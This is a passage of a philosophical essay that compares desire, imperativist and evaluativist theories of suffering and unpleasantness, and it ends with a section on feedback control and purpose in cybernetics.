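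Minding has to be an occurrent desire, but Miller's dislike was occurrent too, since it moved his hand. So the person in the cast must differ from Miller in having an additional desire, about the unpleasant experience and not just the sensation. This raises a doubt, because people with an itch will find it difficult to say whether they have one desire or two.

Miller also worried that the account becomes absurdly complicated when someone wants their suffering to stop, because they would then want not to be wanting not to be wanting the sensation to be absent. Brady answers that people want an experience to stop, and they don't have to know that it is partly made of desires. Similarly, people can know that London is south of Manchester without having a philosopher's definition of knowledge in mind. He admits that complexity may be an unavoidable drawback of his account.

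Brady accepts this consequence because he does not think unpleasantness is enough for suffering, even when it is intense. Kauppinen reports Brady's observation that a person can be tired, hungry or lonely without suffering, whereas boredom can amount to suffering although it isn't intensely unpleasant. Some evidence suggests that patients make a similar distinction. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults*, a study that adopts Brady's definition, cites a finding that nearly one fifth of emergency department patients who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering. This fits Brady's view, but it also fits any other view on which suffering requires more than pain, and some of the patients may have thought "suffering" too strong a word for an injury such as a broken wrist.

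### Infants, animals and desires nobody notices

Jennifer Corns, who has a rival theory of suffering, objects that young children and animals cannot have desires this complicated. She doubts that her one-year-old can desire not to desire not to hear the lawnmower. If suffering required such a desire, the child could not suffer.

Brady (2022), in *Suffering as Experiential*, replies that the child doesn't have to be aware of disliking a sensation. He calls such desires "theoretical posits", needed to explain why unpleasantness motivates us and why it matters. If people could find these desires by introspection, he says, presumably everyone who theorises about painfulness would already be a desire theorist. The child only needs to be able to mind her unpleasant experience, and he thinks even one-year-olds can mind unpleasant noises.

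That deals with dislike, but minding is harder because it has to be about the unpleasant experience. A baby who screams at a lawnmower evidently minds the noise, but it is much less clear that she has a desire about her experience of the noise. Bain notes that babies seem to lack the introspective sophistication that desires about unpleasantness arguably require. Brady could reply that minding is also a theoretical posit, but a desire that the lawnmower stop explains the screaming equally well and is simpler to attribute to a baby.

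Pain researchers are having a similar argument. According to *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*, Timothy Wideman, Peter Stilwell and colleagues criticised a definition of suffering based on the integrity of the self because it leaves out animals, preverbal children and people whose disabilities limit their higher cognition. A desire about one's own experience requires less cognition than a sense of personal identity, but it may still require more than a baby with colic is capable of.

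Scientists accept entities they cannot see when nothing else explains the data as well, so much also depends on whether we need an unnoticed desire to explain why we scratch an itch. A felt-quality theorist will say that the way the itch feels already explains it, and an evaluativist will say that we scratch because the itch represents something as bad. If either explanation is as good as Brady's, there is no other evidence for the unnoticed desire.

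### Grief looks at the world

Kauppinen raises a different problem, that grief is about the person who died, not about the feeling. A mother who has lost her child in an accident suffers, but it would be odd if she wanted her unpleasant state to end. She wishes her child would miraculously come back, and if she thinks about her grief at all, she may find it the right response. Brady could say that she wants the feeling to stop and also has a further desire that it continue. Kauppinen replies that only someone with a theory to defend would insist that she wants it to stop, and that such a desire does not fit what grief is like.

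Korsgaard makes a related point about pity in a footnote. If people who pity someone wanted only to end their own discomfort, they could take a tranquilliser. She quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who observed that they would then run away or shut their eyes, which people seldom do.

Brady does discuss grief in his reply to Corns, though for a different reason. He argues that a mild unpleasant feeling would be an inadequate response to the death of someone we love, and that fitting grief is intense enough, or about something important enough, to make us want it to stop. Many bereaved people may want this, but the mother in Kauppinen's example wants only her child and has no desire for her grief to stop. Brady's argument does not show that she isn't suffering.

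In Kauppinen's own account, suffering still involves resistance, but what the person resists is their situation. He starts from the philosopher John Hick's suggestion that to suffer is to wish "violently or obsessively that our situation were otherwise". Kauppinen adds that the person sees the situation as calling for change, feels a pervasive aversion to it, and believes they cannot change it, at least for now. A pain counts as part of the situation, so the account covers toothache as well as grief. When his wisdom tooth became infected, he could think about nothing else, and his children's ordinary requests irritated him intensely. He says that a pain that does not transform someone's world in this way is not suffering, however intense it is.

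This handles the grieving mother much better than Brady's account does. It also changes what counts as resistance, because someone who believes that nothing can be done may have stopped trying to do anything. It may still demand a lot of infants, who would have to take the change to be out of reach, though Kauppinen allows that they can perceive this without believing it. *The dual structure of ‘total pain’*, a paper on palliative care, presents both accounts without choosing between them. The choice could affect care, because a dying patient may want the nausea gone, or may want not to be leaving two small children, and an antiemetic helps only with the nausea.

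Murat Aydede, Matthew Fulkerson and Hilla Jacobson hold that the desire involved in unpleasant pain is about the body rather than the experience. As Bain presents their view, an unpleasant pain consists of an experience that represents bodily damage or disturbance, plus a desire that this bodily condition not obtain. A baby could have such a desire without thinking about experiences. Bain objects that the pain may be an illusion. If a fault in the central nervous system makes an undamaged foot hurt, the person's desire that the foot not be damaged is satisfied, but the pain is no less unpleasant. A defender of the view might reply that the damage only has to seem present. Bain answers with the case of Ed, who strongly desires not to be standing on a cliff edge and is looking at one through a virtual-reality headset. He knows that he is safe and may feel no fear at all. His experience need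 not be unpleasant, even though he seems to be in the situation he desires not to be in.

### Aversion is more than a frustrated desire

Ed's case suggests that a desire the world appears to frustrate is not enough to make an experience unpleasant. One missing element might be aversion, which several philosophers distinguish from wanting the opposite.

Kelley describes Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the talent and slowly accepts that he never will be one. On the usual version of the theory that well-being consists in getting what we want, this is bad for Jason because his desire goes unfulfilled. Kelley thinks this version appeals to the wrong attitude. A person can fail to get what they want without having any negative attitude to the outcome, and it is strange to call a situation bad for someone it does not bother at all. Kelley therefore proposes a "dissonance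 constraint", on which nothing is bad for you in itself unless you have a negative attitude toward it, and holds that what is bad for you is getting what you are averse to.

Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, supports the distinction with an example about ants. He would hate to be covered in them, but he takes no particular delight in walking to work each day without ants on him. If someone spilled a bucket of ants over him, he would be much worse off than a person who doesn't care about ants, but if no one did, he would be hardly better off than that person.

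Pallies illustrates this with rough numbers. A desire that is mostly aversion might raise well-being by 1 when satisfied and lower it by 5 when frustrated. For a desire that is mostly attraction, such as looking forward to a treat, the figures might be 5 and 1. If a desire's strength determined both effects in proportion, the stronger of these two desires would have the larger effect both when satisfied and when frustrated, but neither does. Pallies concludes that what we call a desire is often a mixture of two attitudes, attraction and aversion, and that only aversion lowers our well-being when it is frustrated.

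Pallies and Kelley are writing about well-being, but their point also applies to unpleasantness. A passenger on a night train might love the rattling to stop without hating it at all. She has an intrinsic desire that the sound not be occurring, and it is occurring, but she is missing a pleasure rather than having an unpleasant experience. So "a desire that the sensation not be occurring" should mean an aversion to the sensation, not an attraction to its absence. Kelley's summary of Heathwood's theory already describes it in terms of aversion, so this clarifies the theory more than it changes it.

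It doesn't fully explain Ed's case, however. Even if he is averse to cliff edges, he may still stand there comfortably in his headset. Perhaps an aversion has to be active before anything feels bad.

### Resistance as a pull on attention

*Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* offers one way to understand taking hold. It treats the relevant kind of desire as motivational salience, a brain mechanism that draws our attention to certain things because of what they mean for our motives. Suffering would then be an unpleasant experience with aversive motivational salience. A hungry gull presumably has this mechanism, so the proposal avoids the difficulty about babies and animals.

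The essay draws on research that separates wanting from liking. In studies of people who took drugs such as cocaine, suppressing the brain's dopamine systems could reduce how much they wanted the drug without changing how pleasant they rated it. If wanting an experience to stop were separable from finding it unpleasant in the same way, a person could have an unpleasant experience with hardly any aversion to it. But the writer notes that the unpleasantness of physical pain may not be separable from the aversion to it, and regards the question as unsettled.

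A commenter on the essay preferred to describe suffering as displeasure plus involuntary attention to it. On that view, wanting comes afterwards. You may be able to ignore some discomfort easily, but as soon as you think about it, you want it to stop. The essay's writer answered that displeasure sometimes drives attention away from an unpleasant thought instead. The two also discussed a watch that beeps every ten minutes in a silent room. Each beep grabs the listener's attention, but not necessarily because the listener wants anything. The writer replied that a beep attracts attention because it is strong or sudden, which is a different mechanism from motivational salience.

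So attention alone isn't resistance. One of Bain's examples shows this, though he devised it to criticise a different theory. Stan is walking barefoot on a beach, waiting for the moment the sun slips below the horizon. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone and feels a brief, intense pain that does no damage and doesn't upset him, but it draws his attention to his foot and he misses the moment. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much, and he misses it too. The version with the pain is still slightly worse for him.

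The proposal needs the word "aversive" to explain the difference. If an aversive pull comes from something unpleasant, it cannot also explain unpleasantness. The essay treats unpleasantness and desire as separate ingredients of suffering, so it doesn't claim that it does. The proposal therefore competes with Brady's notion of minding, but not with his notion of dislike. It is also unclear whether the two ideas could merge. The writer observes that we are averse to a bear when we are afraid of it, and wonders how the same mechanism could be directed at an experience.

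### Do we dislike pain because it hurts?

Most critics of desire theories object, in some form, that these theories get the explanation backwards, since people say they want a toothache to stop because it hurts.

Bain's version depends on what a person in agony is asking for. Suppose you howl "I want the pain to stop" and a doctor gives you morphine, which sometimes removes all of a pain's unpleasantness but leaves the pain. You would presumably feel that you had got what you wanted. Suppose instead that the doctor gives you a drug that replaces the pain with an equally unpleasant itch. The pain has stopped, but you would complain that the doctor had misunderstood you. You wanted the unpleasantness to stop. But desire theorists need a desire about the pain, because they hold that this desire makes the pain unpleasant.

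They might say that the desire is about the unpleasantness after all. The unpleasantness would then consist partly of a desire that this very unpleasantness not occur, so we could not say what the desire was about without mentioning the desire again. Bain calls this unattractive. It would be like defining a nuisance as anything people want to be rid of because it is a nuisance.

Brady's two levels allow a better reply. The howl expresses minding, a desire about an unpleasant experience. People have this desire because the experience is unpleasant, as they say. Dislike of the sensation is a separate desire, which the patient need not know about. Morphine removes the dislike and with it the unpleasantness, so the patient gets what they howled for. The other drug brings a new sensation that the patient dislikes as much as the old one, so they still have an unpleasant experience to mind. This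 gives the right answer in both cases without requiring any desire to be about itself.

The desire theorist can therefore agree that we mind pain because it hurts, but must deny that we dislike the burning or stabbing sensation because it hurts. This is easier to deny, because everyday remarks about pain do not distinguish the sensation from its unpleasantness. Someone who can't stand coriander may say that they dislike the taste because it is disgusting, though the same taste would not be disgusting to someone who enjoyed it. People dislike burning sensations in particular because, as Korsgaard says, biology has made us that way. This is a cause of the dislike, not a reason for it. Some readers will find this unsatisfying, but felt-quality theorists also rely on something they do not explain further, the badness of a feeling.

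The same question comes up about why pain is bad for us. Brady argues against Corns that pain is bad because it is painful, and that we don't need anything more basic to understand this. But on his theory, painfulness consists of something more basic, a sensation and a dislike, so one can ask where the badness lies. Bain sees two possibilities, which he illustrates with the example of wanting your sick mother to be well.

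On one view, if you want someone to be well, your desire makes her illness bad for you. For pain, this view implies that your dislike of the sensation makes it bad for you. Bain objects that the unpleasantness seems bad, not the sensation.

On the second view, the combination of her being ill and your wanting her not to be ill is bad for you. This gives you as much reason to take a pill that stops you caring as to cure her, which is hard to believe. Bain adds that having a desire frustrated in this way is not a feeling, since our desires can go unfulfilled while we are unconscious.

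The second possibility seems much more plausible for pain than in the case of mothers. A pill that stopped you disliking a sensation would be a good painkiller, and on this theory morphine sometimes works that way. Brady's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it particularly appealing that one can relieve suffering by ending either the sensation or the desire that it not occur. As for unconsciousness, Bain grants in a footnote that the pain experience itself frustrates this desire, so the desire cannot be frustrated in this way while the person feels nothing.

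Two more of Bain's characters are harder to accommodate. Coolman has an intensely unpleasant pain. He is capable of wanting the unpleasantness to stop, but when he considers the matter, he finds that he doesn't. Strangelove wants the unpleasantness of her pain for its own sake. If unpleasantness were bad only because we want it not to occur, Coolman's pain would not be bad for him in itself and Strangelove's would be good for her. Bain thinks both conclusions are wrong and is inclined to see both characters as irrational.

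Brady can avoid these conclusions. On his definition, neither pain would be unpleasant unless the person feeling it disliked the sensation, so each person still has a desire that the pain frustrates, which can make the pain bad for them. But Coolman does not mind his pain, so by Brady's definition he is not suffering. That sounds right for a mild pain, but many people will not believe it about agony, and they will have to conclude either that suffering does not require minding or that Coolman is wrong about what he wants.

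## Resistance as a command contained in the feeling

Coolman is easier to accommodate if the opposition lies in the pain itself, as imperativists hold. On their view, his pain is unpleasant as long as it contains a command, even if he has no wish to obey it.

Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, illustrate the difference between describing and commanding with two sentences, "Ben is closing the door" and "Ben, close the door!" The description is true or false, and anyone who accepts it forms a belief. The command is neither true nor false, but Ben can obey or disobey it, and accepting it motivates him to close the door. Some philosophers think the two sentences have the same content and differ only in how the speaker puts it forward. Barlassina and Hayward suspect that these philosophers could restate most of imperativism in their own terms.

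On this view, sights and sounds mostly give you information about the world. Seeing a red apple makes you reach for it only if you already want an apple, whereas a toothache seems to motivate you whatever else you want. If the toothache contained a command, that would explain why it motivates you, because the function of commands is to get people to do things.

Imperativists disagree about what the command is. Suppose George has his right hand under scalding water. Part of his experience describes a burning disturbance in the hand, and the command that makes the experience unpleasant could be any of the following:

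- "See to it that the disturbance in your right hand does not exist!" This is first-order imperativism, which Martínez defends. "First-order" means that the command is about the body or the world, not about the mind.
- "Less of that sensation!", where the command belongs to a separate mental state directed at the sensation. This is higher-order imperativism, which Colin Klein has proposed.
- "Less of this experience!", where the command is part of the experience it is about. This is reflexive imperativism, the view of Barlassina and Hayward.

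Klein accepts first-order commands as well. As Kauppinen (2020) explains in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, Klein takes thirst, hunger and itches to be commands to drink, eat and scratch that interrupt us much as a fire alarm does. Klein thinks pain's sensory character also comes from a first-order command, but its unpleasantness comes from a higher-order one.

### Commands about the body

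A dog or a baby presumably has no opinion about whether its pains have authority over it, so how could a command move it? Martínez, in *Pain as Reasons*, answers by treating a command as a ranking of ways the world could be. A toothache corresponds to a ranking that puts situations without the cavity above situations with it. Desires, plans and tiredness correspond to other rankings, and the creature acts on the overall ranking that disagrees with them least:

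D(S) = w₁ × K(R₁, S) + w₂ × K(R₂, S) + …

Here S is a candidate for the overall ranking, R₁ and R₂ are the rankings that belong to particular states, and K is the number of pairs of outcomes that two rankings put in opposite orders. Each w is a weight between 0 and 1. The creature acts on the S with the lowest total.

Martínez's example is Iris, who has a toothache, is sleepy and intends to study all night. For simplicity, suppose there are only three outcomes (treatment tonight, study and bed), and each of her states ranks its own outcome first and the other two as tied. The toothache has a weight of 0.5, the plan to study 0.3 and sleepiness 0.2. The order "treatment, study, bed" reverses one pair in the ranking for study and two in the ranking for sleepiness, so its weighted total of reversals is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the lowest possible. If a painkiller reduces the toothache's weight to 0.1,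 the best order is "study, bed, treatment", with a total of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Iris can change the weight of her plan fairly freely, but Martínez suggests that she has very little choice about the weight of a pain.

This shows how pain could motivate without any beliefs about authority. But a plan to study also has a ranking and a weight, and it need not feel like anything. Barlassina and Hayward similarly object that hunger and itches plausibly contain commands to eat and scratch but do not always feel bad. Kauppinen replies that mild thirst may be mildly unpleasant. That is believable for thirst, but less so for the appetite people enjoy before dinner.

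Misery raises the opposite problem. Alice, who has depression, spends the day lying still in bed. She doesn't want to feel miserable, but there is nothing in the world she wants to change. Martínez could say that her misery contains the command "Don't do anything!", and Kauppinen similarly suggests that some depression contains a command to stop pointless activity. Barlassina and Hayward answer that depressed people seem to lose their urges rather than have a strong urge to keep still.

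*Loopy Regulations* (Barlassina and Hayward, 2019) adds evidence from experiments on rats. Researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste, because rats gape and shake their heads at unpleasant tastes and stick out their tongues at pleasant ones. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat more even though they find the food unpleasant. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala refuse solutions containing more than 0.2 percent salt, although their faces suggest that they enjoy the taste. If an unpleasant taste were a command to get less of the food, we would expect the stimulated rats to eat less.

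Martínez could reply that the stimulation creates a stronger urge to eat, which overrides the command, much as the cook with the hot pan overrides the command to let go. Barlassina and Hayward explain the other rats in the same way, by supposing that the damage to the amygdala produces an overriding signal not to eat salt. The experiments are good evidence that liking and eating can occur without each other, but they don't show what the command in an unpleasant taste is about.

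### Commands about experiences

A higher-order command concerns the right sort of thing, since people in pain do want to feel differently. But it is hard to say whether the command or the sensation feels bad. If the command does, George has an unpleasant command to get rid of a sensation that isn't itself unpleasant, and it would make more sense for him to want to be rid of the command.

If the sensation instead feels bad because a separate command is directed at it, then a command to have more of a sensation should make that sensation pleasant. But Barlassina and Hayward point out that smokers often crave the feeling of smoke in the throat while they are feeling it, and get no pleasure from it.

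In some cases, there may also be no sensation for a command to be about. In 1999, Ploner and colleagues described a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the areas of the cortex that process bodily sensation. Laser pulses on his right hand caused pinprick-like pain at 200 millijoules. On his left hand he felt no pain even at 600 millijoules, but from 350 upwards he reported something "clearly unpleasant" that he wanted to avoid. He couldn't describe its quality or say where it was, and he rejected every word the researchers suggested, including "warm", "touch" and "burning". Klein could suppose that the man had an unconscious sensation, but the damage to his cortex makes this unlikely.

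Reflexive imperativism easily accounts for this patient. George has a single experience made up of a description and a command to have less of that whole experience. The stroke patient has only the command, and someone with pain asymbolia has only the description. The theory also gives an answer to the heterogeneity objection, since nausea, grief and burns could all contain the same command and differ in everything else. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, specifies that "this experience" refers to a type, so the command is to get less of this kind of experience.

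The theory depends on the difference between a command that is part of an experience and one that merely occurs with it. Barlassina and Hayward compare this to the difference between having two beliefs, that the sun is shining and that the sky is blue, and having one belief that both are true. The comparison clarifies the distinction but doesn't show how to determine whether a particular command is part of an experience. To avoid a counterexample they raise themselves, they have to say that the smoker's craving never becomes part of the sensation of smoke. The only evidence for this is that the smoke isn't pleasant, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

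### Acts that change the feeling

*Loopy Regulations* bases its argument for reflexive commands on how unpleasant feelings regulate themselves. Such a feeling prompts an act that changes the feeling. For example, when Zoe sprains her ankle, the unpleasantness of the pain motivates her to take a painkiller, and the pain fades.

If the pain were only a command to mend the ankle, this loop would be a side effect, since an act that helps the ankle usually relieves the pain as well. But Zoe knows that a painkiller won't mend her ankle, so a command to mend it does not explain why she takes one. If the command is "Less of this experience!", taking a painkiller is a way to obey it.

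A reflexive command also does not specify what to do. Barlassina and Hayward imagine an animal with an injured ankle that tries to walk normally, feels the pain and changes its gait. Over time it learns that sleeping in a certain position makes the ankle hurt less in the morning. Because injuries call for many different responses, evolution could not have equipped complicated animals with a separate instruction for each. A general command to reduce the unpleasantness lets an animal learn what works.

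Zoe's taking a painkiller is good evidence that she wants to feel less pain, but a desire theorist can also explain it by saying that she is averse to the pain and acts on that aversion. Barlassina and Hayward object that this leaves the aversion unexplained, as though Zoe merely happens to dislike her pain. They think an experience's content can make a reaction intelligible, as a stick's looking straight makes sense of treating it as straight. But one could equally complain that, on their theory, the pain merely happens to contain a command against itself.

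### Martínez's reply

Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, agrees that first-order imperativism cannot explain how pain could motivate us to act against the pain itself, but he denies that pain does this. G. E. Moore observed that when we try to examine our sensation of blue, we find only the blue. Similarly, Martínez thinks that when we attend to the painfulness of a toothache, we find only the tooth and a demand to do something about it. He considers the impression that the pain is about itself an illusion, like the impression that a visual experience is itself blue.

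According to Martínez, people avoid pain because of a more general habit of avoiding unwelcome experiences. People with a spider phobia, for example, spend less time than others looking at pictures of spiders, but psychologists do not conclude that seeing a spider contains a command to stop seeing it. He also cites research that distinguishes patients who treat pain as a temporary nuisance from patients whose main aim is to avoid it. The avoiders tend to be more anxious and do worse. He concludes that getting rid of the pain is not everyone's first motivation.

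The spider comparison is not decisive, because the phobic person is also afraid. If the fear is unpleasant, Barlassina and Hayward can say that the fear contains the command. They can also say that patients who put up with their pain are overruling a command.

Martínez's objection from evolution is harder to answer. Marvin Minsky invented, and Claude Shannon built, a machine whose only function, once switched on, was to switch itself off. It is hard to see why evolution would produce a mental state whose function is to end itself. Reducing pain helps an animal survive only if the animal does so by protecting its body, so pain's real function seems to be to protect the body. Martínez also thinks that "Avoid that bodily harm!" is just as general as "Less of me!", so it can cover the same variety of injuries.

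Barlassina's point about types helps a little, because a state whose function is to reduce the number of similar experiences in future can teach an animal to avoid their causes, whereas Minsky's machine learns nothing. But this still benefits the animal only by protecting it. Barlassina also responds to a related argument about how people choose by imagining the future. He says that evolution modifies what already exists, and people tend to think about the future by simulating experiences, so evolution may have built their decision-making around experiences. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the pain of animals that may never imagine the future. Martínez himself says that none of his arguments is conclusive.

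### Evaluativism

Evaluativists agree with imperativists that an experience feels bad because of its content, but they think the content is a kind of description. In Bain's version, which Kauppinen quotes, an unpleasant pain represents a bodily disturbance and represents it as bad for the person "in the bodily sense". Peter Carruthers applies the idea to all unpleasant experiences, so that fear of a bear represents the bear as bad. Neither version requires the person to have a concept of badness, just as a person can see a shade of green without having a concept for it.

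On this theory, resistance is a response to the feeling. George pulls his hand away because he experiences what is happening to it as bad. Kauppinen thinks the best argument for evaluativism may be that pain makes our actions reasonable as well as causing them. If your ankle hurts, it seems to make sense to keep your weight off it, and experiencing the damage as bad would explain why.

Imperativists doubt that a description can motivate anyone who has no relevant desire. Barlassina and Hayward also describe a person who bites into a habanero pepper by mistake and gulps down milk, despite knowing that the pepper has not damaged their mouth. Bain answers a similar objection by comparing pain to a stick that looks bent in water even when we know it is straight. The comparison explains why the mouth still seems to be in a bad state, but people who know that a stick is straight don't usually treat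 it as bent. Perhaps, though, the person drinks the milk to stop the burning feeling rather than to repair their mouth. If so, evaluativists have to explain why the person drinks milk in the same way as they explain why people take painkillers.

Other cases separate feeling bad from representing something as bad. Two doctors both see a severe injury as bad, but only the inexperienced one finds the sight unpleasant. Barlassina imagines a saint who has helped save a village from bandits. Her pride represents what she did as good, but it feels unpleasant because she believes a servant of God must remain humble. He also imagines a man who wakes up miserable although nothing in his life seems bad to him.

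An evaluativist could say that the experienced doctor judges the injury to be bad but no longer sees it as bad. We would then need to know what makes an experience, as opposed to a judgement, represent something as bad. Kauppinen has found few arguments on this point. He suspects that such a representation, once explained, will turn out not to be fundamentally an evaluation.

If evaluativism is true, unpleasantness doesn't require resistance. An experience could represent an injury as bad even in a creature that never wanted to do anything about it.

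### Killing the messenger

If an unpleasant pain is only a message about the body, taking a painkiller looks as foolish as killing a messenger for bringing bad news, as Plutarch says King Tigranes did. If the message is right, we should attend to the injury, and if it is wrong, we could disregard it. This objection applies to both evaluativism and first-order imperativism.

Bain challenges imperativists, who hold that pain contains a command, by imagining an evil genius who rewires you so that gentle caresses cause excruciating pain and real injuries don't. You would know that the pain's command was mistaken, but you would still want to get rid of it. Bain asks why being told to stop what you are doing would be so bad.

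Martínez replies that the command has become spam. Iris has already made a dentist's appointment for the morning and can do nothing more about her tooth tonight, but the toothache keeps disrupting her other plans. Taking a painkiller is as sensible for her as it is for smokers to cover up the health warnings on cigarette packets, or for doctors to click away automatic alerts when there are too many.

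Barlassina and Hayward object that Zoe wants relief as soon as she sprains her ankle, when she could still put ice on it or see a doctor. If Martínez counts every insistent command as spam, his theory covers too much, because it also treats the pleasure of an orgasm as an insistent command, to get more stimulation, and people don't want to silence that. He later answers that people often avoid experiences quickly and automatically, without first deciding that nothing else can be done. He also points out that pain takes up attention and can lead to insomnia and depression. These are good reasons to avoid pain, but they seem to leave out the main one, since a patient with nothing else to do all afternoon would still want an anaesthetic for an operation.

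Bain answers that unpleasant pains are bad for us, and we have a standing desire to avoid what is bad for us. But it isn't clear why representing something as bad should be bad for us. Barlassina and Hayward point out that it is very good to believe that jumping off a cliff would be terrible. Bain thinks that in pain we encounter badness in a special way, which a belief doesn't provide. They reply that the belief and the experience could have the same content, so content would no longer explain the difference. Bain could accept this, but then the way we experience the badness would be part of the explanation, and his view would be closer to felt-quality theory.

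Kauppinen, who defends a first-order theory of his own, separates feeling bad from wanting the feeling to stop. On his view, we take painkillers because we are displeased at feeling bad, but we can feel bad without being displeased about it. This fits his example of the mother who doesn't want her grief to end.

The objection does not apply to higher-order and reflexive imperativists, because on their theories taking a painkiller does what the command requires. Grief is harder for them to explain. Reflexive imperativists have to say that the mother's grief contains the command "Less of this grief!" They can say that she disregards it, but then the command is as hard to detect as Brady's unnoticed desires.

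### Commands that nobody obeys

If unpleasantness is a command, suffering could require resistance within the experience itself but none from the person, who could be entirely passive or even welcome the pain.

An experience can still feel bad when the agent ignores the command it contains. Barlassina and Hayward describe the motivating force of an unpleasant experience as a capacity, and a distraction or a stronger motive can stop it from having its usual effect. For example, a marathon runner can keep running while in pain. So the lack of any attempt to escape is poor evidence that nothing feels bad.

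A command that the person cannot carry out can feel bad too. Kauppinen gives the example of a Finnish fan who is displeased that Sweden has won. The fan's displeasure contains a command to prevent such results, and being unable to prevent them doesn't make him feel better. Barlassina and Hayward suggest that in misery, a person's decision-making system may try a few things and stop when none of them helps. The person then lies still but goes on feeling terrible, because the command remains.

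It is less clear whether a creature could receive such commands if neither it nor its ancestors had ever been able to act. Martínez favours a theory on which a state contains a command because it has the biological function of bringing something about, a function it has because this helped the creature's ancestors survive. Barlassina and Hayward sketch a similar theory without committing to it. A paralysed person's pain would still contain a command, because pain led that person's ancestors to protect themselves. But if Strawson's Weather Watchers come from a long line of rooted creatures, the sting they feel in hail has never led to movement, so it would contain no command to get out of the hail. It might still contain a reflexive command if turning their attention elsewhere eased the sting and this had somehow been useful.

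Some imperativists also place a condition on the subject who receives the command. For Kauppinen, an experience feels bad only if its command has authority for the subject, and that authority comes from one of the subject's own concerns, such as not getting hurt. He uses this to explain pain asymbolia. On his theory, therefore, an experience can feel bad only to a subject that cares what happens to it, which is close to having a desire.

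Barlassina and Hayward think that only fairly complex creatures have reflexive commands, and suppose that spiders and snails may manage with fixed responses. They count human infants among the creatures that have these commands, citing evidence that babies of six to eight months can represent other people's mental states. Even if this evidence is sound, we can infer little from it about newborns.

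Commands can probably also occur without any feeling. When an anaesthetised animal's limb withdraws by reflex, the nerve signal to the muscle has the biological function of moving the limb, which seems to be enough for a command on the theory of content that Martínez favours. A reflexive command requires an experience only because its definition mentions one. Minsky's machine, when switched on, is in a state whose function is to end itself, and nobody thinks the machine suffers while it is on. Barlassina and Hayward can reply that this state isn't an experience. But they hoped to explain how an experience feels by its content, so they must still explain why a command against itself feels bad in George and like nothing in the machine.

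## Feedback control and whether a controller is an agent

Minsky's machine does the same thing whatever its surroundings, but a thermostat adjusts to them, heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. If correcting an error is enough to count as resisting a state, the thermostat resists cold, and it is also an agent on the least demanding notion of one.

### Purpose as control by error

The idea that some machines literally have purposes goes back to a short paper by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

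Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider an object's inputs and outputs and ignore its internal structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that this is vague and rely on examples. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving toward a final position. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose built into the way it works.

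The torpedo has this purpose because its distance from the target, which is its error, controls what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback. In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the input instead of correcting the error.

Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their classification includes some that doesn't use it. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any new signal from the frog to alter the strike. The first jerk of a hand from a hot pan is probably similar, so even the most obvious case of moving away may involve no correction until the jerk is over.

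They also describe feedback as signals from the goal, which is a problem when the goal is absent. In the 1890s, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave some ducklings a tin of water every morning. On the sixth morning he left the tin dry, and they went through the motions of washing in it for about ten minutes, though there was no water to send them signals. The next day they soon gave up, and the day after that they walked up to the dry tin and left. Their behavior is easier to explain if they were comparing what they sensed with some standard of their own, which is how later control theorists describe feedback.

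### The loop in numbers

Carey, Mansell and Tai (2014), in *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control*, use one equation for the inside of a control system and one for the outside. Leaving out the short delay in sensing, they come to this:

e = r − p

p = o + d

Here r is the reference value, p is the sensed value, and e is the error. The system's output is o, and d is the disturbance, meaning everything else that affects the sensed value. In a car with cruise control, the reference might be 55 miles an hour, and a hill is a disturbance. The engine must work harder uphill to keep the speed the same, but the system does not need to predict the hill, because the hill's effect on the car's speed shows up in the error.

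We also need a rule for how the error changes the output. A simple one is that at each step the output changes by a fixed fraction k of the error:

new o = old o + k × e

Suppose the reference is 0, k is 0.5, the output starts at 0, and a disturbance of 8 arrives and stays. The sensed value is 8, so the error is −8 and the output moves to −4. That brings the sensed value down to 4, and each further step halves it. If the output cannot exceed 3 in size, it stops at −3 instead of reaching −4, and the sensed value never gets below 5.

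| Step | Sensed value, no limit | Output, no limit | Sensed value, limit of 3 | Output, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −7 | 5 | −3 |

The unlimited loop offers no resistance at the start, when the error is largest. Its output grows as the error shrinks, and has to stay near −8 even once the error has practically gone, because the disturbance is still there. Similarly, someone holding a door shut in a gale has to keep pushing even though the door is closed.

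With the limit, the controller resists by pushing as hard as it can but gets no further, like a person leaning on a door that stays a hand's breadth open. If someone cut the connection to the output, the sensed value would stay at 8, and there would be an error but no push.

So the size of the error and the strength of the opposition are different quantities. After three steps, the limited loop has the larger error (5 against 1), but the unlimited loop has the stronger opposition (7 against 3). A theory that identifies felt badness with error would rank the two loops differently from a theory that identifies it with opposition.

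Correction can also make an error grow. If each correction were two and a half times the error, the sensed value would run 8, −12, 18, −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots further with every turn. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient has little or no tremor at rest, so the swinging comes from attempting the movement.

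### Variables that matter for staying alive

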